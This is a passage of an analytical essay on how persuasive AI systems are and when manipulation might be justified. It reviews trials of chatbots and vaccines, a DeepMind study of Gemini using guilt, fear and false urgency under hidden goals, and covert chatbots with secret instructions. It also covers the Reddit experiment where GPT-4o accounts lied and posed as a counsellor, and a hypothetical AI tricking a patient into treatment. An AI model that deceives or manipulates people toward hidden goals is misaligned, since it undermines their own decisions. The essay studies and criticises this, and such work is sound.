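Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive each group was. Under the limits, people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well understood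 they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters were making only about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made twelve, and they did so in shorter conversations. Each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones.

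The limits also changed message length and speed together. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, they would expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', because opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend not to last as long. It didn't, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### Better reasons or just more of them

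More information can give people better reasons. If Ruth has heard about one frightening side effect, she would probably decide better after learning how rare it is, how doctors treat it, and how it compares with the diseases she is risking. A persuader that explained all this in one evening would be doing what a good doctor does given enough time.

But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check medical claims that fast. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had little success spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims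 did.

Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An AI can be very accurate on a narrow medical subject. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, GPT-4 Turbo made 15,559 claims while promoting the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. An AI model fact-checked all of the claims and found that only 0.4 percent were medically inaccurate.

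Even a low error rate adds up over many claims. If each claim had an independent 0.4 percent chance of being wrong, a conversation with 37 claims would contain at least one error about 14 percent of the time. At a 5 percent error rate, the figure would be about 85 percent. Ruth's persuader presumably makes fewer mistakes than any current system, but she can't easily confirm this, and a persuader can also mislead her by selectively presenting true facts.

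### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in most persuasion experiments know what the conversation is about and have agreed to have it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot adding political arguments while people used it for ordinary tasks. They built an assistant that could search the web and help with everyday tasks, and had people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for another eight weeks.

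One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert arguments did have a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

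One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its group, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, the subject had still never come up for 40 percent of the group. Even among people who did hear the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. Passing remarks seem to be a weak form of persuasion. When basic income came up in a conversation, the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 for the open one.

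Participants who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade them, and were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. But they trusted it about as much as the other groups trusted theirs, and used it just as often.

An earlier test within the same project is more worrying for Ruth. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had hidden instructions to present social media favourably instead of giving a balanced view. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert remarks on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden bias apparently has much more effect when it slants answers about the topic the person is discussing. If Ruth asks the persuader about side effects,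 a slanted answer is likely to influence her far more than a remark about ageing made while it books her train tickets.

The open conversation also made opponents of basic income more favourable to it, by 0.22 standard deviations, and supporters less favourable, by 0.42. Both groups may have learned something, because each heard the case against its own view. But since the AI could move people either way, its success in persuading someone is hardly evidence that its conclusion was right.

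### Manipulative tactics and how well they work

An experiment that measures only how much an AI persuades people can't show whether it used good reasons or tricks. Simon (2026) complains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that people often confuse persuasion with manipulation. Manipulation needs its own tests, which have to measure how often an AI uses manipulative tactics separately from how often those tactics succeed.

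In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make choices about public policy, investments or health. They told one version of the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. They gave another version the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, but didn't tell it to use the tactics. A third group of people read cards that favoured one side and didn't talk to the model.

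Akbulut and colleagues had an AI check the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the version instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent of replies from the version without those instructions. An AI with a goal may therefore use such tactics even when nobody has asked it to.

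Using these tactics more often didn't reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on other people or groups, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, were associated with more. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

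The health results are closer to Ruth's case and less reassuring. People had to choose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. The version of the model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's initial preferences than either the other version or the cards. But Akbulut and colleagues found no significant differences in whether people would give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or ask to consult a health adviser. The model was also less effective overall on health than on policy or investments, and participants found it more repetitive. Its safety training may have made it follow its instructions more closely, or the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews by other users.

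Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails. By that standard, a persuader that tries to make Ruth feel guilty has harmed her even if she hangs up unpersuaded. Measuring only whether persuasion succeeds would leave out this harm, and would not distinguish an honest explanation that changed her mind from a trick that did.

### Vaccines and cancer screening

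Several trials have tested whether chatbots can persuade people to accept something good for their health. In some, the chatbot changed people's stated intentions, and in others it changed their behavior. Intentions and behavior are less closely linked than one might expect.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, assigned 1,297 parents to talk with a chatbot for at least three minutes, read government leaflets for as long, or do neither. All had a child who, as far as they knew, hadn't had the HPV vaccine. Two versions of the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations, and the leaflets raised it by 0.53. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect. The chatbot and leaflet groups reported no more vaccinations than the parents who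 did neither, although 45 days may be too little time to arrange one.

The larger HPV trial, in which an AI fact-checked the claims, had a similar result. Among 7,368 Americans, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate by about 10 points out of 100 for sons and 8 for daughters. A government brochure raised them by about 8 and 6, and the difference was not statistically significant. The senior researcher on the first trial says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test."

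*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial of AI messages with 915 American adults who had never been screened for bowel cancer. The messages raised their intention to take a stool test by 12.9 to 13.8 points, compared with 7.5 for existing materials written by experts. A chatbot did no better than a single AI-written message, even though people spent about three minutes longer with it. For colonoscopy, which is much more unpleasant, AI did no better than the expert materials. The trial didn't establish whether more people went on to have either test.

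Most of the evidence about what people do comes from chatbots that do more than argue. The closest match to Ruth's offer is a free vaccine for older people in Hong Kong against pneumococcal disease, which can be fatal. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 374 people aged 65 or over to one of two chatbots, which contacted them in four successive months. One sent everyone a standard video. The other first asked people whether they intended to have the vaccine. Those with no intention of having it saw a video about the risks of the disease, while those who were ready got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place to go.

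Receipts showed that, a year after the last session, 29.4 percent of the second group had had the vaccine, compared with 18.7 percent of the first. The more successful chatbot mostly followed a script and looked up answers in a database, so it was far less capable than the systems that beat the debaters. It did not persuade most of the unwilling. At the end, 45 percent of its group still had no intention of having the vaccine, compared with 51 percent of the other group.

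Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found a bigger gap between attitudes and behaviour. They gave some of 2,671 Chinese parents two weeks' access to a chatbot built on a large language model. In that group, 7.1 percent had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent of parents who received only the usual information. Most of these were bookings, and only 1.3 and 0.1 percent of the daughters had actually had the vaccine. Yet the chatbot didn't significantly change how many parents were willing to vaccinate, which was already around seven in ten. It probably helped willing parents to act, partly by getting many more of them to consult a health professional. (Most parents in China have to pay for this vaccine, so it was not a free good.)

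In a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong, about 68 percent of the chatbot group received a flu vaccine, compared with 2 percent of the control group, according to *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*. This effect is so much larger than the other results that it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

If Ruth keeps putting off the appointment, these trials suggest that even a simple chatbot could help by finding a convenient clinic and asking her to pick a day. They give much less reason to think a chatbot would change her mind if she had thought about the treatment and didn't want it. Few of the people who changed their behaviour seem to have been firmly opposed beforehand, and most of the trials that measured persuasion found that chatbots did no better than a good leaflet.

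### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI's persuasive ability had affected elections and found almost none. During the 2026 American midterm elections, a few campaigns used chatbots to discuss politics with voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

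At those rates, 170 out of 10,000 voters would reply and between 17 and 34 would keep going. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people moved by about 14 points after talking to the AI. If each of the 170 moved that far, the average shift over all 10,000 would be only about a quarter of a point. A campaign has to get people to talk and then keep listening, which participants in experiments have already agreed to do.

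Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But these were advertisements rather than conversations, and many other things affect an election. Tadepalli also points out that the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject failed to reach real audiences, but that report dates from 2024, when AI systems were considerably less capable.

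Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also gives real-world evidence more weight than laboratory results, and judges current AI to be somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general. That judgment covers diplomacy, building relationships and starting movements as well as winning arguments, so AI could still be better than professionals at typed debate.

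One experiment outside the laboratory did have a large effect. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to run accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, the accounts did better than 98 percent of human users, whereas an internal OpenAI test had put the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Persuaders outside experiments may do better partly because they ignore the ethical rules that researchers normally follow. But the forum's users already wanted an argument, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention.

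Ruth's persuader is better placed than a political campaign if it manages her prescriptions and has chatted with her for ten years, because she already listens to it. But she may still change the subject when it mentions the treatment, and Velez and colleagues' results indicate that having someone's attention for other purposes doesn't help much by itself. The persuader would need her to agree to a proper conversation about the treatment, or would have to wait until she asked about it.

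### What carries over to a far stronger persuader

The results against debaters and canvassers are best read as a minimum. The AI had only text, 14 minutes and no previous relationship with the person, and it still did better than people who persuade for a living. A stronger system with more time should do at least as well in the same setting. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that honest persuasion alone sets a high minimum for how persuasive AI could be. The easiest way to get someone to do something is often to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhumanly good at both. This argument fits Ruth's case well if she has misread the leaflet, but much less well if she doesn't want to depend on the persuader.

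The coached debaters' tie with the slowed-down AI shows that speed and length gave the AI of 2026 most of its advantage over experts. This result is harder to apply to a persuader that understood Ruth far better, which might need only fifty words. The debaters succeeded with about five claims per conversation, which suggests that the choice of claims can matter a lot. Experiments on tailoring messages to individuals don't settle how much that understanding would help. Akbulut and colleagues note that one earlier study found messages fitted to a person's psychological profile much more persuasive, while another found only small effects. A profile also contains much less information about a person than ten years of conversations.

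The weak result from eight weeks of covert remarks also doesn't limit what a stronger persuader could do covertly, because Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and gave it its aim only through written instructions instead of training it to persuade. A system that could predict when Ruth was open to an argument wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up by chance. It might also be harder to notice, although nobody has tested this.

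People would probably still struggle to recognise false claims from a more capable persuader, and might struggle more. It could make a false claim more plausible, or choose one that Ruth was unlikely to look up, while she would be no better at checking. If it were honest, she would benefit from its knowledge, but she would still be unable to tell true claims from false ones.

None of these experiments focused on people with settled refusals. Before the first HPV trial, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating at an average of 27 out of 100, which is low but well above zero. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They found some sign that the open conversation moved people with stronger opinions less, though this depended on how they analysed the data. If Ruth refuses because her faith forbids the treatment, she is unlike most of the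 people AI has persuaded so far.

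## Whether benefit or later thanks justifies the means

Suppose the persuader gets Ruth to accept the treatment by slipping her late sister's expressions into its letters. At ninety she is healthy and grateful. If anyone objects to the letters, the persuader can point to the fifteen extra years or to her thanks.

### Wronging someone while helping them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. On that view, the letters would be innocent. The encyclopedia also notes that showing that a nudge helps people doesn't settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them. Similarly, a neighbour shouldn't let himself into your house while you are out, even if he does you a favour by mending the tap.

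Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Hardly anyone would want Irving to let the bomb go off instead.

One explanation is that Irving wrongs Tonya, but the lives he saves outweigh the wrong. Philosophers call a wrong of this kind "pro tanto". Another is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and the presumption fails here, so he doesn't wrong her. On both views, Irving may manipulate Tonya if that is his only option. If an honest appeal would also get her to talk, he should make it on the first view, but on the second he has no moral reason to prefer it.

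Each view may be right about different cases. A footballer who feints left and runs right tricks the defender without wronging anyone, because the defender has agreed to a game in which people do this. Ruth hasn't agreed to anything similar, so the persuader needs to show that the benefit outweighs the wrong, and it can't show this if honesty would have worked about as well.

The Encyclopedia also describes a case closer to Ruth's. Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her decision, and he plausibly acts rightly on balance. But it seems he would have done better to find a way to help her without manipulation, which suggests that he did her some wrong.

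Suppose Ruth decides in January to have the treatment and wants to cancel in February because she dreads the needle. A persuader that manipulates her into keeping the appointment could compare itself to Irving. Suppose instead that she had refused for ten years, accepted one evening after watching a frightening film, and wanted to cancel the next morning. A persuader that treats the acceptance as her real decision and the cancellation as backsliding is choosing the decision it prefers.

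### What the wrong consists in

The usual explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own choices. This doesn't fit the case of the abusive partner well, because Irving helps Tonya carry out her own choice. One could reply that he undermines her autonomy briefly but strengthens it overall, which would explain why his act is both regrettable and justified. But this reply also supports the persuader's defense. Thirty healthy years would give Ruth many more choices than fifteen, so almost any trick that prolonged her life might count as a gain in autonomy.

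Sarah Buss thinks autonomy has fairly little to do with why manipulation is wrong. According to the Encyclopedia, she argues that manipulators don't take away their victims' choices and usually rely on the victims to choose. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it.

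The Encyclopedia suggests some replies. One is that false beliefs can stop a person from reaching goals she has chosen autonomously, which seems to be a kind of loss of autonomy. Another is that the manipulation people welcome in a romance may be a kind that isn't wrong. The second reply seems to apply to Ruth, whose case differs from a romance. Two people on a date each know roughly what the other is trying to do and can do the same in return, but Ruth has no comparable power over the persuader.

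Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses another person's decision-making for the manipulator's own ends. This seems to leave out a benevolent persuader, whose only end is Ruth's welfare. In his 2025 work, Renzo answers that someone who manipulates you for your own good has adopted your happiness as an end, but doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes. That describes the sister's phrases well, since Ruth may want to be healthy and still think that what she does for her health is up to her. His answer wouldn't apply to a nurse who distracts Ruth during the injection at her request.

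Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is wrong in itself. On her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. According to the Encyclopedia, this view is difficult to defend because Gibert has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and we need independent reason to believe that right exists.

If the persuader lies to Ruth or searches private messages for her sister's expressions, it is fairly easy to name a right of hers that is infringed. It is harder when the persuader only chooses the word "lose" carefully in a letter. One candidate is her right to decide what happens to her body. Many medical ethicists think manipulation can invalidate consent, and if it does, the nurse who gives the injection infringes that right however much good the injection does. But philosophers disagree about which influences invalidate consent, for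 much the same reasons that they disagree about what manipulation is.

Under each of these explanations, Ruth can benefit and still be wronged. Her thanks may be a better defence, because they seem to show that she has no complaint.

### Which of Ruth's judgements counts

The standard "better off, as judged by themselves" relies on Ruth's own judgment, which may differ depending on whether she judges the treatment before the persuader influences her, afterwards, or under better conditions than either.

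Sometimes it doesn't matter when we ask whether the person approves. In his 2017 comment on the standard, Sunstein describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is very glad to get them. Luke approves of the treatment both before and after the reminders.

Sunstein's harder cases involve people who have no clear preference beforehand. A default puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If it had put her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that too. Thomas, who is seriously ill, can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas is content either way, so asking him afterwards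 can't show which advice was better.

Thanks is evidence of good influence only if it is more likely after good influence than after bad. Suppose a human doctor's advice is equally likely to suit a patient or not. Patients thank the doctor 90 percent of the time if the advice suited them and 30 percent of the time if it didn't. The chance that the advice suited a patient who says thank you is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. Now suppose a superhuman persuader's advice is also equally likely to suit people or not, but it gets thanks from 99 percent of the people its advice suits and 98 percent of the others. The same calculation gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98), or about 50 percent, so the thanks is almost no evidence that the advice suited them.

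If the persuader keeps talking to Ruth after she accepts and kindly helps her see the good side of her decision, it will have partly caused her later approval, even if it didn't plan to. If she had refused, it might have helped her just as kindly to feel at peace with refusing.

People can also be thankful for the result but not the method. At ninety, Ruth might be delighted to be alive and furious about the letters. If she never finds out about them, her thanks is no evidence that she approves of them. A survey of healthy ninety-year-olds would also leave out most of the people who declined the treatment, including any who were content with their choice and have since died.

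Sunstein concedes that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes the test by changing what people want. He recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. But he thinks the test still rules out some nudges. If a redesigned cafeteria leads Gretchen to choose salad and she doesn't like it, the nudge fails. This usefully limits a cafeteria manager, but it barely limits a persuader that can get nearly everyone to like the result.

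For cases like Mary's, Sunstein suggests examining people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they must make an active choice. If welfare means years of health, both methods probably favour the treatment, since nearly everyone accepts it when asked, though Ruth is one of the few who don't.

One could avoid these problems by using Ruth's judgement from before the persuader influenced her. The persuader can't have produced that judgement, and Sunstein writes that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. But if Ruth refused because she feared a side effect that doesn't exist, relying on her earlier judgement would preserve the mistake.

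### Sugden's and Scoccia's criticisms

Sunstein wrote his comment in response to the economist Robert Sugden, who had accused Thaler and him of switching between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". In a 2017 reply, Sugden objects to the idea that a nudge replaces an old preference with a new one. He thinks a nudge changes the context in which someone judges, and that another context can change the judgement back. Thomas may agree to the operation, then read a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery and wish he had declined. His judgement depends on the context, so it can't determine which context he should judge in.

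Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein need "latent preferences" to choose between contexts. These are the preferences people would reveal if they had full information and made no psychological errors. He sees no grounds in psychology for believing that people have them. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) similarly objects that Thaler and Sunstein measure mistakes against a person's "purified" preferences, even though behavioural economics, the field their proposals rest on, has found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

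Scoccia (2019), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, argues that it is hard to say whether behaviours such as smoking and overeating are irrational. But he agrees with libertarian critics that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously. Scoccia seems to think people have true preferences that nudgers neglect, whereas Sugden doubts that nudgers can assume such preferences exist.

How far these objections apply to Ruth depends on why she refuses. If different wording would change her answer, Sugden's objection applies, and it is unclear what her own judgement is. If she would refuse under every description because her faith forbids the treatment, her preference doesn't depend on context. Sugden doesn't object to the standard in such cases, and the standard clearly requires leaving her alone.

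Sugden also accepts the standard for people who acknowledge a problem with self-control, but he questions how common they are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 percent said yes. Sugden replies that this is a very low threshold, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. He would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them. When a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locks gamblers out of their accounts, users locked about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if each account belonged to a different person, that would be only about 6 percent of users in a year.

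The same method could help with Ruth's dread of needles. The persuader could offer to make it harder for her to cancel on the day of the appointment. If she accepted, she would show that she wants help against her fear. A persuader that only infers this from her behaviour has much weaker evidence.

### Two boxes and a diamond

One could ask what Ruth would want if she knew more, instead of what she thinks now or later. Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a superintelligent AI should aim for, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but wrongly guesses box A and asks for that. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

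Volition can also include what people would want if they thought faster or were more like the people they wish they were. If Ruth wishes she weren't afraid of needles, for example, her volition might be what she would want without that fear.

Yudkowsky measures how far a volition is from the person's present self. Fred would readily agree with a volition at a short distance if someone explained it. He would need long education and argument before one at a medium distance became obvious to him in retrospect, and he would find one at a long distance incomprehensible. Learning that a side effect doesn't exist is probably a short step for Ruth. Deciding that she doesn't mind depending on the persuader might be a medium one, if she would ever take it.

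Yudkowsky argues that a human friend shouldn't go beyond the short distance, because people are bad at predicting such things and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to superhuman agents. A genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it on his orders wouldn't be helping him. Ruth's case differs because she isn't ordering the persuader to do something dangerous, and it can respect her refusal by doing nothing.

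In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI works out what people would want by using a model of their minds. The essay is mainly about combining the volitions of all humanity, but the AI would have to estimate each person's first. If Ruth's persuader did this, nobody else could easily check the result. If the estimated volition was only a short distance from her current wishes, someone could explain it to her and see whether she agrees, but a superhuman persuader might get her to agree readily to almost anything. The check would be more reliable if an ordinary doctor explained it.

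Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be slower to act on a distant volition to do something than on one that serves as a warning against something people will regret. Whether this protects Ruth would depend on the baseline, as with gains and losses. It seems to protect her if accepting the treatment counts as doing something, but the persuader could present the same prediction as a warning that she will regret refusing.

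Knowing someone's volition doesn't determine how to act on it either. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including advising him to ask for B, opening both boxes, burning box A, and secretly moving the diamond into box A. These reflect very different attitudes to Fred, even if he gets the diamond every time. If Ruth refuses because she dreads needles, an honest equivalent of moving the diamond would be to develop a tablet and tell her about it, leaving her mind as it is.

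### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a less ambitious test, which people could actually carry out. A statement by an AI is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in these conditions when two things are true:

- She has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the choice.
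- She has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because the test doesn't require her to reason well or draw the right conclusions from the information. Tarsney leaves this out deliberately, because if the test required perfect rationality, somebody would have to decide what a perfectly rational person believes and values, and AI systems would end up promoting the views of their developers or regulators. For the same reason, Tarsney opposes letting AI systems act paternalistically for the foreseeable future, for instance by hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe.

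The test also depends on what Ruth would endorse for herself as she actually is, which may differ from what she would do in the better conditions. If she had read everything about the treatment, she would have no reason to see an independent doctor to learn more, but she might well recommend that her less informed self see one.

This standard is close to the idea of a settled refusal, but it depends on an influence's results. Suppose Ruth would endorse the treatment under semi-ideal conditions, and the persuader gets her to accept it by exaggerating her risk of dementia. By Tarsney's definition, the exaggeration isn't manipulative, because it moves her choice closer to the one she would endorse. It is deceptive under a parallel definition for beliefs, since it moves her belief about the risk further from the one she would endorse. The letters in her sister's style might be neither, if they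 move her toward the treatment without distorting her beliefs. Tarsney focuses on results because the aim is to protect people from harmful effects of AI, so the test may miss a wrong in the method.

Evaluators could run the test by comparing what people choose at first, what they choose after talking to the AI, and what they endorse after seeing the evidence and taking time to think. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work per AI model. The alternative is to train separate AI systems on the results of careful human inquiries and have them assess other systems' statements. If the law required people to use these assessors, Tarsney would want very strong assurance that they were trained in a politically neutral way, for example on feedback from a random sample of the population.

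The persuader could bias the test even if somebody else ran it, because it may control which facts become public and in what order people see them. An independent evaluator could prevent some of this by looking for missing studies and varying the order.

Testing other people also wouldn't show what Ruth would endorse. If 90 of 100 informed people in her situation accept the treatment, she could still be like the 10 who decline, particularly if her faith matters more to her than theirs does to them. She would have to take the test herself, and she might not want to spend a month reading about a treatment she has already declined.

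### What the tests imply for each kind of refusal

The judgements are easiest to compare if the reason for Ruth's refusal is known.

| Reason for refusing | Her judgement before | Her judgement after treatment | Her volition | Her semi-ideal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief about a side effect | Against | Probably in favour | In favour, at a short distance | In favour, if the evidence convinces her |
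| Delay or dread of the needle | In favour of the treatment, but against going today | Probably in favour | In favour, if she wishes she could overcome the delay or dread | Probably in favour |
| Faith, or not wanting to depend on the persuader | Against | Depends on whether her values have changed | Against at a short distance, unclear further away | Against |

When Ruth is mistaken about a fact, most of the judgements favour the treatment, but not tricking her into it. The persuader can tell her the truth, and if that changes her mind, a trick would have gained her nothing.

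The case for manipulation is stronger when she dreads the needle, because she already knows that the injection is safe, so telling her the truth may not help. If she has said that she wants the treatment, the persuader resembles Irving keeping Tonya away from her abusive partner. The persuader would still do better to ask her what would help, since she might suggest a numbing cream or a friend to go with her.

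When Ruth refuses the treatment because of her faith or her wish for independence, only a judgement she makes after being influenced, or a prediction of what a much-changed Ruth would think, could favour it. These are the judgements that the persuader can most easily produce or get wrong. If it talked her out of her faith and she then thanked it, her thanks would be evidence that it had changed her values, but not that her earlier values were mistaken.

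The table assumes that someone knows Ruth's reason. People's reasons can be hard to learn, as a charity in Kenya found when it offered people free money.

### Free cash in Homa Bay

GiveDirectly, an American charity, gives cash to poor households without conditions. Its usual payment in western Kenya was about $1,000. In the areas where it first worked, nearly everyone accepted, including over 95 percent of those it asked in Siaya County. When it moved to neighbouring Homa Bay in 2015, about 45 percent of households declined, according to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016).

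The offer seems to have been good. J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households* reports that GiveDirectly's transfers improved economic and psychological well-being in a randomised evaluation in Kenya. GiveDirectly explained the refusals mainly as scepticism. People found it hard to believe that a new organisation would give away roughly a year's salary, and rumours linked the money to cults and devil worship.

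The charity responded with radio appearances, testimonials from past recipients, and help from local leaders. Refusals fell from 80 to 20 percent within two months in parts of one area, but stayed at around 40 percent for weeks in another. If the households in the first area were similar throughout, about three quarters of the initial refusals were open to change. But the figures don't show whether people had learned that the rumours were false or had simply followed their neighbours. They also don't show whether the 40 percent still refusing in the second area had firm objections or had heard unconvincing explanations.

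*The gift of free money* (Schmidt 2022) draws on fifteen long interviews around a market town in Homa Bay, with people who had received or refused GiveDirectly's cash, people who weren't eligible for it, and former field staff. Some people had heard that the cash was "blood money", for which they would later have to sacrifice a family member. Others told of a huge snake in Lake Victoria that vomited up the money. A former GiveDirectly officer said that a local politician had helped spread such rumours after failing to get control of the cash.

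These beliefs were false, but some of the distrust was reasonable. People in the area knew politicians who gave out money in return for votes. GiveDirectly meant its brochure about possible uses for the cash to show that recipients could spend it freely, but the people Schmidt interviewed remembered only respectable uses, such as houses and cattle. In Siaya, some chiefs told recipients that the donors would return only if people spent the money on iron roofs. One woman had waited three years for money that a field officer had promised her, although she was in a study's comparison group and was never due to get any.

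One man refused the money because his father and his church leaders had taught him not to take anything for free. When Schmidt offered him about five dollars as thanks for the interview, he laughed and turned that down too. His refusal therefore seems to have been settled and to have had little to do with rumours about GiveDirectly, so better information might not have changed it. A villager similarly told PBS that people can't be comfortable taking money they haven't worked for, although a person can feel uncomfortable and still accept.

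Schmidt objects to treating the refusals as a technical problem for outreach teams to fix. He argues that people in the area understood money as part of relationships, and a gift from an unknown giver left them wondering what they would owe and to whom. If he is right, someone could stop believing in the snake and still decline the money. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common this was among thousands of households, but GiveDirectly wasn't a neutral judge either. It had considered leaving the area and stayed partly because moving would have delayed a large research project and raised its cost.

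People can also accept a free good because of a mistaken belief. In Siaya, a rumour spread that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, had arranged the payments to make up for past political injustices. Several field officers thought the rumour had helped people accept the programme. A persuader that cared only about getting cash to poor families would correct the rumour about the devil but not the one about Obama.

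The Elephant's *The Myth of Unconditionality in Development Aid* (2020), a shorter account of the same research, asks whether GiveDirectly had any right to work in an area where almost half the population refused to take part. The refusals are a good reason to find out what people objected to before trying to change their minds, but they don't seem to justify withdrawing the offer from the people who wanted it. A superhuman persuader would be much better at learning what people objected to, but those who distrusted GiveDirectly would have had even more reason to be wary of the persuader.

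### Whether higher stakes change the answer

Some of the refusals in Kenya may have led to deaths. *Just money, with no strings attached*, a news article reposted on e-mc2.gr, describes a study which found that GiveDirectly's payments to 10,500 households in rural Kenya reduced infant deaths by 48 percent. If 40 in 1,000 babies would otherwise have died, a reduction of that size would save about 19 lives per 1,000 births.

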